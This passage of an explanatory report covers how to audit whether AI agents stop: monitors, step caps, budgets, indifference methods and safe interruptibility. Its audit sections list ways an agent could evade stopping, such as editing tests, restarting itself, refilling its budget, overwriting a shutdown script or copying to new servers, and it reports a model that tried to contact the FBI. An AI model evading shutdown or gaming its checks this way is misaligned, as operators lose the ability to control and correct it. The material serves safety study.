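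| How the loop repeats | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| The program retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| The model keeps requesting tools | 16 |
| Several agents converse with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A workflow returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| A message re-enters the agent | 7 |
| A program keeps running, delegating to or evaluating an agent | 5 |

Of the 74 loops IAL-Scan reported, 68 were real, a precision of 92%. Precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed, so Hou and colleagues gave the same task to a coding agent and to a language model without tools, and found seven more cases. But they did this only for the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, and did not recheck the other 6,285.

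The filtering step also varies from run to run. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, the language model kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. Other models kept as few as 41. One clean run of the tool could therefore easily have missed a real loop.

"Confirmed" here means that reviewers read the code and found no effective limit. They didn't have to see an agent loop forever, and many of these programs may stop promptly in ordinary use. A program with an effective limit may still never meet its termination criterion. For example, an agent that has deleted a file it needs will stop at a 50-turn limit with its task unfinished.

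### When the exit is in the code but the world blocks it

Both tools analyse the program, but an agent can cause damage outside it. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, describes a run in which an agent damaged its own shell, the program that carries out its commands. Afterwards, commands kept failing because a basic system library was missing. The official test program couldn't run either. The agent needed a working shell to repair the damage, yet the unchanged workflow graph still contained a path from "tests pass" to "done".

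Agents often fail to notice such a block. *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose digital agents, counts a loop as the agent's failure even when a broken tool caused it, on the grounds that the agent should have recognized and reported the problem.

An auditor can extend the search by adding facts about the world to the graph. Suppose the agent in the five-node example, with "wait" now connected to "work", can delete a data file while working and can't finish without that file. Each node then splits in two, one with the file present and one with it gone. The forward search reaches eight of the ten new nodes, but the backward search from "done" reaches only the five with the file present. The other three of the eight are "work", "request" and "wait" with the file gone, and they form a trap that the original graph didn't show.

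The drawback is that every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of nodes, so 20 facts multiply it by more than a million. The auditor therefore has to choose which facts to include, and will sometimes leave out the one that matters. A sensible start is to list everything the exit depends on, including the login, files, test program and network, and ask which of these the agent can change.

### Tracing the agent's influence

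A causal influence diagram can help an audit find a stopping condition that may never be met. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph with three kinds of nodes: the agent's decision, facts about the world, and utility, meaning whatever the agent maximizes. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent can observe that fact before choosing. The diagram can't contain loops.

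Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a fact X if the agent's choice affects its utility through X. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility.

The paper's example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. The designer could instead reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's actual opinions would then no longer affect the program's utility, so the incentive would be gone, although the posts could still change those opinions.

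For a stopping condition, the intended chain is

actions → state → measurement → decision → enforcement → utility.

Here "decision" means the judgement that the agent should stop, and the agent's own choices are the "actions". In this chain, the agent affects every later step just by doing its work, since finishing the job changes the state, the state changes the measurement, and so on. The path test alone would therefore flag nearly every condition that depends on the agent's work. An auditor learns more by looking for extra arrows that skip part of the chain:

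- Can the agent change the state in ways other than doing the task properly?
- Can it change the measurement without changing the state, for instance by editing the tests?
- Can it change the decision without changing the measurement, by writing text that the judge reads or by altering the threshold?
- Can it keep running after the decision, by restarting itself or starting a copy elsewhere?

Each "yes" identifies a way the condition could fail by accident, whatever the agent's incentives. To check whether the agent might also gain from the failure, the auditor follows the arrows on to utility. If the agent earns reward for as long as it runs, there is a path from enforcement to utility. If it earns the same reward whether or not it stops, there is no such path, though it could still delete a file by mistake.

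The test shows that an incentive is possible, but not its size or direction. An agent that earns a reward at every step may do better by finishing or by never finishing, depending on the final bonus, but the diagram is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues also point out that someone has to know the causal relationships in advance, and that such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change. For example, an agent that acquires a new permission halfway through a task adds a causal relationship that is missing from the auditor's diagram.

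### Tests on a running agent

An auditor can also put an agent into a dead end on purpose and see what it does. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with puzzle games that agents play by clicking and dragging. In two of the six games, a legal move can make the level unsolvable without warning. The player then has to notice this and undo the move or restart the level.

The researchers could restore any position exactly, so they could compare how agents continued from the same board when given different information. At a dead end, agents mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. When told the board was lost, they restarted it, so they could evidently use the restart button but hadn't realized they should. Most then reached another dead end, whether or not they had a record of the failed attempt. An auditor who runs such a test should also include solvable boards,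 because otherwise an agent that restarted every board would get a perfect score.

A player could often reach dead ends and still do well overall. In the game Bolt Unscrew, the human player reached one in 52 of 69 attempts and the agents in 173 of 439, yet the human eventually solved every set of levels. An audit should therefore record how often an agent recovers as well as how often it gets stuck. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which models try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, reports both rates. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both went in circles in 73% of the medium-difficulty tasks, but Kimi recovered in 29% of these cases and Llama in 17%.

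The auditor can also compare how often the trigger occurs under different policies, which V(s) can't show because it describes only the best policy. Suppose an agent stops within 1,000 steps in 95 of 100 runs, but after further training it does so in only 70 of 100 runs from the same starting points. Chance could explain a gap of about 10 percentage points but is unlikely to explain one of 25, so the training has probably made the agent slower to stop or more likely to get stuck. A lower trigger rate isn't always bad, though, because the earlier agent may have been triggering stops by deleting failing tests. Someone has to check whether the criterion was really true in a sample of the stops.

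Finding rare failures takes many runs. If an agent gets stuck in 1% of runs, there is still a 5% chance that 300 runs in a row will show no problem. Any test also has to end, and an agent that is still working at step 1,000 might have stopped at step 1,001.

### Monitors that can say "undecided"

A monitor watches a single run and reports whether it meets a requirement. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors with three possible verdicts. "True" means that every possible continuation of the run meets the requirement, and "false" means that none does. Otherwise the verdict is "?", or undecided. A verdict of true or false is permanent because it already covers every possible continuation.

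A monitor checking the requirement "the agent eventually stops" returns "true" once the agent stops. But a monitor with no model of the system can never return "false", because it cannot rule out a later stop. Even if the agent has been stuck for a year, the verdict is still "?", meaning inconclusive. Bollig's notes classify requirements of this form as monitorable because a definite verdict always remains possible, although that verdict can only be "true".

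The monitor can reach a verdict of "false" in two ways. The operator can add a deadline, such as "the agent stops within 1,000 steps", which the monitor can report as missed at step 1,001. Or the monitor can use a model of the system that rules out some continuations. If the model assumes that nobody can restore a deleted file, the verdict becomes "false" when the agent deletes the file. That verdict depends on the model being correct, and it is wrong if a colleague has a backup.

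No finite observation can confirm or refute some requirements. One example is "the queue is empty infinitely often", because any finite record is consistent with both a future in which this happens and one in which it doesn't.

The wording of a rule can hide the same problem. In Agentproof's rule language, "if a happens, then b must follow" counts as broken only if a happens a second time before b does. An agent that begins a task once and never finishes it would therefore satisfy the rule that "begin task" must lead to "finish task". The language also has a version of this rule with a step limit, which would catch the failure.

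The information a monitor receives also limits its verdicts. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor can give exact verdicts only if it can distinguish any two histories that need different verdicts. For example, a monitor that receives approvals without task names can't tell which task someone approved. Missing events can also make a monitor miscount. If it should stop an agent after 20 tool calls but doesn't receive the calls made by the agent's helpers, it will stop the agent too late.

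Ferrando also separates attempts from completed effects. For a stopping condition, this distinction matters most for the stop command, because a log entry showing that a script sent the command does not prove that the agent's process has ended.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds finer verdicts, including one for requirements that are still undecided but that the monitor will never confirm as satisfied. This verdict would fit the case of a broken counter, where the queue may well become empty but a monitor that relies on the counter can never detect it.

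### What no audit can decide

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt. The same limit applies to an agent that can write and run programs. If the agent's task is to run a program until the program finishes, predicting whether the agent will finish requires predicting whether that program will halt.

The same limit applies to much simpler systems. Van der Aalst and colleagues show that soundness is decidable for basic workflow nets, a standard mathematical model of workflows. Most extensions make it undecidable, including a step that cancels everything waiting at some point in the workflow. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) proved undecidability for the last variant of soundness that was still open for workflows with cancellation. Letting workflows check whether a queue is empty creates a similar difficulty,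 since two steps that test a counter for zero can be enough to make reachability undecidable.

Even a decidable question can take too much memory to answer in practice. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* that checking ordinary soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the workflow.

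These results rule out a method that works for every system, but an auditor seldom needs one. In a finite model, such as a graph of agent steps or a queue with a maximum length, the forward and backward searches always give an answer. An auditor can also ask whether the agent will stop within 1,000 steps instead of whether it will ever stop. That question is decidable for a finite model, and the answer is easy to observe in a run.

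A yes-or-no answer may still not suit a system that behaves randomly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for such agents, notes that standard temporal logic treats a property as either true or false of a system, whereas the safety of a language model agent is probabilistic. The two faulty ticket queues in the opening example showed how much a yes-or-no answer can differ from a probability.

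### A full audit of the ticket queue

In the earlier example, an agent should stop when its queue of five tickets is empty. We now assume that the queue can hold at most 100 tickets, the supervising script runs under the agent's own user account, and the agent may take at most 20 steps per ticket. The agent earns one point for each ticket it closes.

The auditor first writes down what counts as the end. The agent has stopped when its process and everything it started have ended. The auditor separately checks whether the agent has helped the customers by reading a sample of closed tickets.

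The agent fetches a ticket and handles it, and then the script counts the open tickets. If the count is zero, the script stops the agent; otherwise, the agent fetches the next ticket. If the count query fails, the script retries it. Every step has a path to the stop, so the graph has no traps. But fetching, handling, counting and retrying form one large cycle, and the only limit, 20 steps per ticket, covers a small part of it. The auditor therefore records as the first finding that the loop has no effective limit.

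The auditor now adds the length of the queue, from 0 to 100, and three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has access to the tickets, whether the query works, and whether the script is intact. This gives 101 × 8 = 808 combinations. In this example, the agent can repair the query while it has access, but only the operator can restore lost access or an overwritten script.

The backward search then shows that 605 of the 808 combinations are dead ends for the agent. In 404 of them, the script is gone. In the other 201, the script is intact but the agent has lost access, and either tickets remain or the query is broken. Even an empty queue is a dead end if the query is broken and the agent has no access, because nothing can detect that the queue is empty.

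The number of dead ends is a poor guide to how likely they are, and it matters less than the fact that a single bad command can overwrite the script. If the audit assumes the operator can make repairs, none of the 808 combinations is a dead end, so the auditor should also find out how the operator would learn of the problem.

The auditor can test for an arrow by logging in to a copy of the system with the agent's permissions and trying to change each step.

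| Step | What the auditor tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State | Handling test tickets carefully, then in a hurry | 0.8 new tickets per closure, then 1.2 |
| Measurement | Renaming a field in the ticket database | The query returns an error |
| Decision | Changing the number at which the script stops the agent | The change takes effect |
| Enforcement | Restarting the agent after a stop | The agent runs again |

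The agent can influence all four steps, and it can earn more points by hurrying. With careful work, it closes 25 tickets on average before the queue is empty, and earns 25 points. The queue usually keeps growing if the agent hurries, and it then earns about 870 points on average if the operator ends the run after 1,000 closures. An agent that learns from these points has a strong incentive to work badly.

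The auditor runs the agent three times, first with its access already revoked, then with a broken query, and finally with a normal queue as a control. The agent should report the revoked access, repair or report the broken query, and work through the normal queue.

The trigger rate depends on the size of the test job. Suppose the agent works carefully but has the 1% risk of losing access at each attempt to close a ticket. Twenty runs with one ticket each have a 40% chance of showing no failure, but with five tickets each, that chance falls to 1%. An auditor who tests with small jobs to save time may well approve an agent that fails on larger, real jobs.

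The auditor also checks what a three-valued monitor would report for the requirement "the agent eventually stops", assuming the monitor can observe the agent's process, its access rights and the length of the queue.

| What the monitor observes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's process and everything it started have ended | True |
| Three open tickets, everything working | Undecided |
| Three open tickets, access lost, no operator available | False |
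| Three open tickets, access lost, operator available | Undecided |
| Sixty open tickets and rising, everything working | Undecided |

The last row is the most worrying. If the agent keeps hurrying and the queue has no maximum length, the chance that a queue of 60 tickets will ever clear is (2/3)⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion. The monitor still returns "undecided", as it does for three tickets, because a stop remains possible. The auditor should therefore ask for an alarm on queue length or a deadline that the monitor can report as missed.

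These results hold for one set of permissions. If the operator later lets the agent schedule jobs, the agent can start a copy of itself that the script doesn't track, and searching the same 808 combinations again wouldn't reveal this possibility.

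## Which stopping rules are outside the agent's reach?

An operator can guarantee that a particular agent stops, most simply by counting its rounds and ending the run at a fixed number. This works even though nobody can predict, for every possible agent, whether it will finish its task.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves that a round limit always stops a loop in which one model, the Writer, drafts an answer and another, the Critic, comments on it. The program adds 1 to a counter in each round and halts when the counter reaches the limit T, whatever else is happening, so the loop ends within T rounds.

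The argument doesn't depend on what the models write, so it holds even for output intended to keep the loop going. Shrivastava's program has three other stopping rules, and an experimenter can switch off any of them, but not the limit. Shrivastava also claimed in an earlier version of the project that the drafts would always settle on one final answer, but withdrew that claim because no known property of language models guarantees it.

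Counting up to T is the same as counting T − t down to zero. Alan Turing used a quantity that can only fall in 1949, to show that a program for calculating factorials would end. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) applies the idea to an agent with one budget for tool calls and another for tokens. If neither budget ever rises, and at least one falls by ζ or more in each round, the number of rounds is at most

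(tool budget + token budget)/ζ, rounded up.

With a budget of 20 tool calls and 50,000 tokens, and ζ = 500, the agent stops within 101 rounds. Without the minimum ζ, the agent could run forever by taking actions that use none of its budget, or by using half of what remained each time.

Both proofs also assume that each round ends. If a command hangs, the count never reaches the limit, so a step cap also needs a time limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states this assumption in its own termination proofs. It also excludes runs that are waiting for a person's approval, since no limit on the agent's work can make somebody answer.

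### Joining conditions with "or" and "and"

Under the rule "stop when done or when time T is up", an agent stops by time T even if it never finishes its task. This guarantee requires only that the agent can't affect the clock.

Under the rule "stop when done and approved", the agent can't stop until both have happened, so if either never happens, it never stops. One version of Shrivastava's loop could end early only if the Critic approved the draft. It ran for the full six rounds on all 60 test questions, and might have run much longer without that limit.

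Two conditions can each be met repeatedly but never at the same time. Suppose a coding agent can stop only when its tests pass and a reviewer has approved the code, and any change to the code cancels the approval. If the reviewer keeps asking for changes that break a test, each repair cancels the approval, and the cycle can repeat forever.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists five conditions, any of which ends a run: the agent reaches its goal, hits a step cap, spends its budget, stops making progress or meets a fatal error. Each added condition is another way for a run to stop too soon. An agent can still fake completion under a rule such as "done or time is up", so the operator should record which condition ended the run.

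When conditions give permission to start something, joining them with "and" is usually safer. If a company may release a model only after the model passes a test and an outside auditor approves, blocking either condition prevents the release.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Who counts | Who can reset or refill it | Does it cover outer loops and sub-agents? | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
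| Step cap | The program that calls the agent | Whoever can restart the run or edit the count | Only if they share one count | No new step starts |
| Deadline | A clock, preferably on another machine | Whoever can change the clock or the date | Yes, if it applies to the whole job | A scheduler ends the job |
| Lease | The system that granted the access | Whoever may renew it | Only if they depend on the same access | Access ends, though the agent's process may run on |
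| Watchdog timer | A separate timer | Usually the program it monitors | Only those whose silence it can detect | The timer stops or restarts the program |
| Budget | The program or the company that charges for use | Whoever can add money, possibly the agent | Only if they draw on the same account | Paid services stop, though a process may remain |

Step caps are the most common stopping rule outside the agent's reach. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has a step cap and includes a warning that disabling it may cause infinite loops. But when agents can start other agents, the total number of steps can far exceed each agent's cap. Suppose an agent can take 20 steps and start a sub-agent at each one, and each sub-agent can do the same. If the third level of agents can also take 20 steps each but can't start more agents, the three levels can take 20 + 400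 + 8,000 = 8,420 steps in total. A single cap of 20 shared by all the agents would limit the total to 20.

Repairs cause a similar problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program runs a workflow of several steps, and a failure at one step can send the work back to an earlier one. This restores the attempts available to the steps it repeats. If each step also had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could keep sending work back to each other, with both allowances always showing credit. The program therefore allows R repairs for the whole workflow and never restores that number. The total number of attempts is then at most

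(R + 1) × (the sum of all the steps' attempt limits).

With five steps, ten attempts per step and three repairs, the agent can make at most 4 × 50 = 200 attempts, a limit the operator can calculate before starting.

A deadline is closer to a trigger the agent can't affect, because working slowly doesn't postpone it. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of machines, can end a job at a deadline whatever its code is doing. Temporal, which manages long-running workflows, offers a time limit that covers all the retries of a task. The security of such a deadline depends on its clock and its stopping mechanism. If a script on the agent's own machine checks the time, an agent with administrator rights could set the clock back or stop the script.

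An agent may have full control of a simulation's clock. In *AhaBench* (2026), an agent runs a vending business until day 365, a $500 loss, or 20 days without a successful order. One of the agent's actions moves the simulated date forward. Unless its other actions also do so, the agent could avoid ever reaching day 365 by only reading its messages.

A lease is permission that expires unless somebody renews it. An operator might give an agent a login that lasts an hour and renew it while the work looks useful. If the operator leaves or loses contact with the agent, the access ends within the hour without anyone having to act. A lease fails as a stopping rule if the agent can renew its own login. It can also stop good work if the renewal system breaks down.

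A traditional watchdog timer is a small circuit that restarts a device unless the device's program resets the timer at regular intervals. It catches frozen programs, but an agent busy with useless work keeps resetting it, so a watchdog alone can't limit how long the agent runs. In AhaBench, one successful order every 19 days would keep the 20-day watchdog from firing.

A rule that stops a loop for lack of progress works in much the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues' version can end a loop after three attempts in a row that change nothing. In a test with a limit of ten attempts, a worker that was stuck from the start stopped after three. That saved seven attempts, or nearly six minutes at the typical speed of the real agents they measured. But a worker that kept changing the result without improving it would use all ten attempts.

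### How limits lose their force

A limit that holds within one session can fail across several. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program counts repairs from a permanent record outside the folder where the agent works. When they removed this safeguard, one of their tests never ended, because a count kept in memory resets to zero when the program restarts. Claude Code's turn count also resets when a user resumes a session.

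A limit may also be set without constraining anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues' program came with 69 ready-made loops, each with a time limit, but the program checked that limit only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default setting ended it.

Correcting this exposed a second mistake. Sixty-five of the loops allowed 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. In 31 measured attempts by real agents, the median was 48 seconds, so a typical run would have been cut off during its second attempt. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker took 0.4 seconds per attempt and the limit had never cut off a slower worker.

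### Agents that can refill their own budget

A budget stops an agent only if the agent can't add to it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Only the message cap guarantees that a run ends, because an agent can avoid bankruptcy by earning very little. An agent that did nothing could pay the daily fee for 250 days and would go bankrupt ten days later, but one that earned $2 a day would never go bankrupt. If missed fees don't build up as debt, earning $2 every tenth day might be enough.

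Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to end its run but couldn't. It wrongly concluded that it would fail after ten days without a sale. It announced that the business had closed, found that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to contact the FBI. The announcement had no effect on the bankruptcy rule, which depended on payments.

That model is old, and newer ones are much better at staying solvent. *CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that in a later version of the simulation, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 over a year, on average. At the original fee, that would pay for nearly eight years. Weaker agents still run out of money. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.5-Plus spent three fifths of its money on stock it mostly failed to sell, and placed half its orders with fraudulent suppliers. Its first negative balance started a ten-day countdown. A bankruptcy rule thus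 tends to stop incompetent agents and leave capable ones running, which is the opposite of what an operator worried about capable agents needs.

*A Stochastic Model of Optimal Debt Management and Bankruptcy* (2016) analyses a borrower that promises to declare bankruptcy when its debts reach a certain size. Once they reach it, the borrower always does better by waiting, so its creditors or an outside authority have to enforce the bankruptcy.

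Some agents outside simulations already pay for their own computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Most of the paper is about a hypothetical future in which such agents outlive their owners, but Spore.fun is real, and *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) presents a case study of it. Running out of money only suspends such an agent, because anyone can revive it by sending more.

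Another example is Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the program regularly checks the agent's wallet, economizes when the balance is low, and stops its loop when the balance reaches zero. The agent can also change parts of its own code and the schedule of these checks, so a cloud company that refuses to run unpaid programs limits the agent more dependably than the wallet check does.

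An agent that shuts down when its rent lapses can postpone the shutdown by paying again. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) simulated file-sharing servers that paid their own rent in bitcoin. Without income, the servers expired on a predictable schedule, but with enough income they kept running.

It is unclear how many agents could do this for long. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including computing, tools and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that revenue and that running cost would just break even, but the two figures come from different systems. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence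 that agents could support themselves over long periods. The vending results suggest that agents are getting better at supporting themselves, at least in simulation.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with plenty of money still stops if somebody switches off its server. Qu and colleagues agree, but add that an agent could survive by copying itself to new servers faster than people shut down the old ones. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) goes further and claims that no human can intervene to stop agents like Spore.fun's. These agents run in sealed parts of a processor, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter them. The owner can still unplug the machine, so the claim holds only if other machines are ready to take over.

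### What hard limits cost

A fixed limit doesn't adjust to the task, so an agent may solve an easy problem in one round and waste the rest, or run out of rounds shortly before solving a hard one. Shrivastava tested several alternatives on 60 questions that required combining facts from different texts. The Writer and Critic normally ran for six rounds, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

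One alternative measured how much the meaning of the draft changed from round to round, and stopped after two small changes in a row. In one example with a threshold of 0.06, the change fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007, so the loop stopped after four rounds. The full version could also stop when the judge's score no longer rose, which required running the judge in every round.

| When the loop stopped | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
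|---|---|---|---|
| After the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| After three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| When the meaning stopped changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version with the judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| At the best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the 38% that Shrivastava presents as a success for adaptive stopping, with no measurable loss of quality, and keeping the first draft did best of all the practical rules. The original limit was too high for these questions. They had short answers and the models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about long programming jobs, where later rounds are more likely to help. The last row shows that a better draft often existed, but none of the practical rules could identify it.

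An agent can also adapt if it knows how much of its budget remains. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this on 217 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to answer, mainly because it kept calling tools that found nothing useful. The program began warning the agent once it had used 65% of its budget. The agent then finished every question, and average token use fell by about 12%. The researchers chose these questions because the agent had got stuck on them, so the reduction would be smaller on ordinary questions.

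In the shutdown tests, an agent failed if it hurried after a budget warning, but hurrying is useful when the operator wants an answer before the money runs out. A program still has to enforce the limit.

Setting a limit therefore involves a compromise. After finding that their time limits were too short, Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed 90 seconds per attempt, just above the 75th percentile of the measured attempt times. If they had allowed enough time for the slowest attempt, which took 271 seconds, the attempt cap would nearly always have ended the run before the time limit did.

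A limit on run time can make a task impossible to finish. If a job needs 15 hours, each run can last at most ten, and nothing carries over between runs, the agent will fail no matter how many runs the operator pays for.

### Tidying up without delaying the stop

The decision to stop should not depend on whether the agent is ready. A sudden stop can leave a database half-moved, so a designer might let the agent reach a safe point first. But under the rule "stop when time is up and the agent is at a safe point", an agent that always has another operation under way never has to stop.

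Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve the last part of the time limit for winding down. If the limit is W and the reserve is r, ordinary work ends at W − r, and the agent then has at most r to write down what it has done and what remains. With a 60-minute limit and a ten-minute reserve, ordinary work stops at minute 50 and the agent stops at minute 60. If the agent hangs or uses the reserve badly, it loses only those ten minutes. Adding the ten minutes after the limit instead would extend the limit to 70 minutes.

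There are two exceptions. The emergency switch stops the agent with no time to wind down, since an operator who uses it presumably wants the agent to stop at once. The program that checks the agent's work may run past the agent's time limit, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. This program has its own time limit, by default as long as the agent's, so a 60-minute run could take up to two hours.

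A written handover lets the next run continue a 15-hour job, but it doesn't repair a half-moved database. A ten-minute reserve is too short if putting the records back takes 20 minutes. The operator can reserve more time, or have the agent move the records in small batches, each of which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. This is slower, but killing the agent then loses at most one batch.

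## Can an agent be made indifferent to when it stops?

Designers can't always prevent an agent from influencing when it is stopped. If an operator decides when to stop the agent by watching its work, the agent influences that decision through everything the operator sees. Designers can instead try to remove the agent's reason to influence the stop, so that it gains nothing by delaying or causing it.

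### Compensating the agent for a stop

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before betraying anyone. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this. Armstrong's method adjusts the AI's utility function, the numbers it assigns to outcomes, so that these two outcomes have equal value.

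Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Let N be the utility the agent gets from its normal work, and S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives N. If somebody does, it receives S + f, where

f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press].

E is the expected value, and the designer's program calculates f separately for each action the agent might take. The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

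In the earlier example of Thornley's theorem, an agent expected to close 100 tickets without a press and 40 with one, so it gained 24 tickets by trying to prevent the press. The compensation here is f = 100 − 40 = 60, and the three options are now worth

leave: 0.5 × (40 + 60) + 0.5 × 100 = 100

prevent: 0.1 × (40 + 60) + 0.9 × 100 = 100

cause: 0.9 × (40 + 60) + 0.1 × 100 = 100.

If preventing the press takes time in which the agent could have closed one ticket, preventing it is worth only 99, so the agent leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't sacrifice anything, however small, to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then f is the same whatever the agent does.

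A fixed bonus of 60 wouldn't be enough. If a batch of easy tickets raised N to 300, a press would still be worth 100, and the agent would again want to prevent it. The program therefore has to keep recalculating f as the agent's prospects change. It also needs access to the agent's utility function, and a language model doesn't have one that a designer could edit.

### Why the agent lets its button break

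The compensation also removes the agent's reason to keep the button working. Suppose the ticket agent can speed up its work by overwriting the script that shuts it down, and would then close 101 tickets instead of 100. A press would no longer stop it, and S penalizes that heavily, with a value of −1,000. The compensation becomes

f = 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101,

so the agent expects 101 whether or not anyone presses the button. It destroys its own off switch for the sake of one ticket. A harsher penalty in S wouldn't help, because f would cancel that too.

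Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent wouldn't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines halt when somebody presses the button. They consider this flaw hard to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. According to them, another version, by Armstrong, avoids the flaw, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

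The agent in *Corrigibility* also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after each bad outcome so that people would press it.

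Armstrong's original paper recommended tying the compensation to an event with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. No arm could then make the event depend on the coin. An operator's decision to press a button does not have a fixed probability, because a good operator reacts to what happens.

It can be useful in itself for an agent to act as if an event were impossible. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists this as a goal called effective disbelief, separate from the goal of making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change its probability.

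### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and take it indoors, so it earns nothing. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of its task values a trip at only 0.5 and learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want it to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

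Whether it does so depends on the target towards which its learning algorithm moves its estimates. Let Q(s,a) be the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s. If r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state, two common algorithms use these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′,a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

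Suppose the robot has just gone outside, with r = 0 and γ = 0.9, and it estimates the value of carrying a box at 10 and of driving back indoors at 2. If nobody interrupts it, Sarsa and Q-learning both have a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the operator's button forces it to drive back, Sarsa's target falls to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while Q-learning's stays at 9. If half the trips are interrupted and the estimates for carrying and driving back don't change, Sarsa's estimate for going outside averages 5.4. A Sarsa robot would then prefer an indoor job worth 6, while a Q-learning robot would still go out.

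This works only if the interruption replaces the robot's action. If a person picks the robot up and carries it indoors, the interruption becomes part of the environment, in which trips outside often end indoors without a reward. Q-learning would learn to avoid those trips as readily as Sarsa would. The button therefore has to make the robot drive itself back.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the robot can get from any state to any other, that rewards are bounded, and that the updates shrink at a suitable rate. The robot must try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always stopped it at the same place would prevent this, because the robot would never find out what lies beyond.

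The solution is to let the button fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, a press works with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has visited that state and c is a constant above 0 and at most 1. With c = 1, the button never works on the first visit, works 90% of the time on the 100th, and 99% on the 10,000th. A smaller c makes the button more reliable, but few operators would want it to fail even occasionally when the robot is near a cliff.

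Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that one version ignores interruptions if its target uses the next action the agent's own policy would have picked, instead of the one the operator forced. Researchers had suspected that safe interruptibility depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. This version of Sarsa still learns about its own policy, so that difference can't be the explanation.

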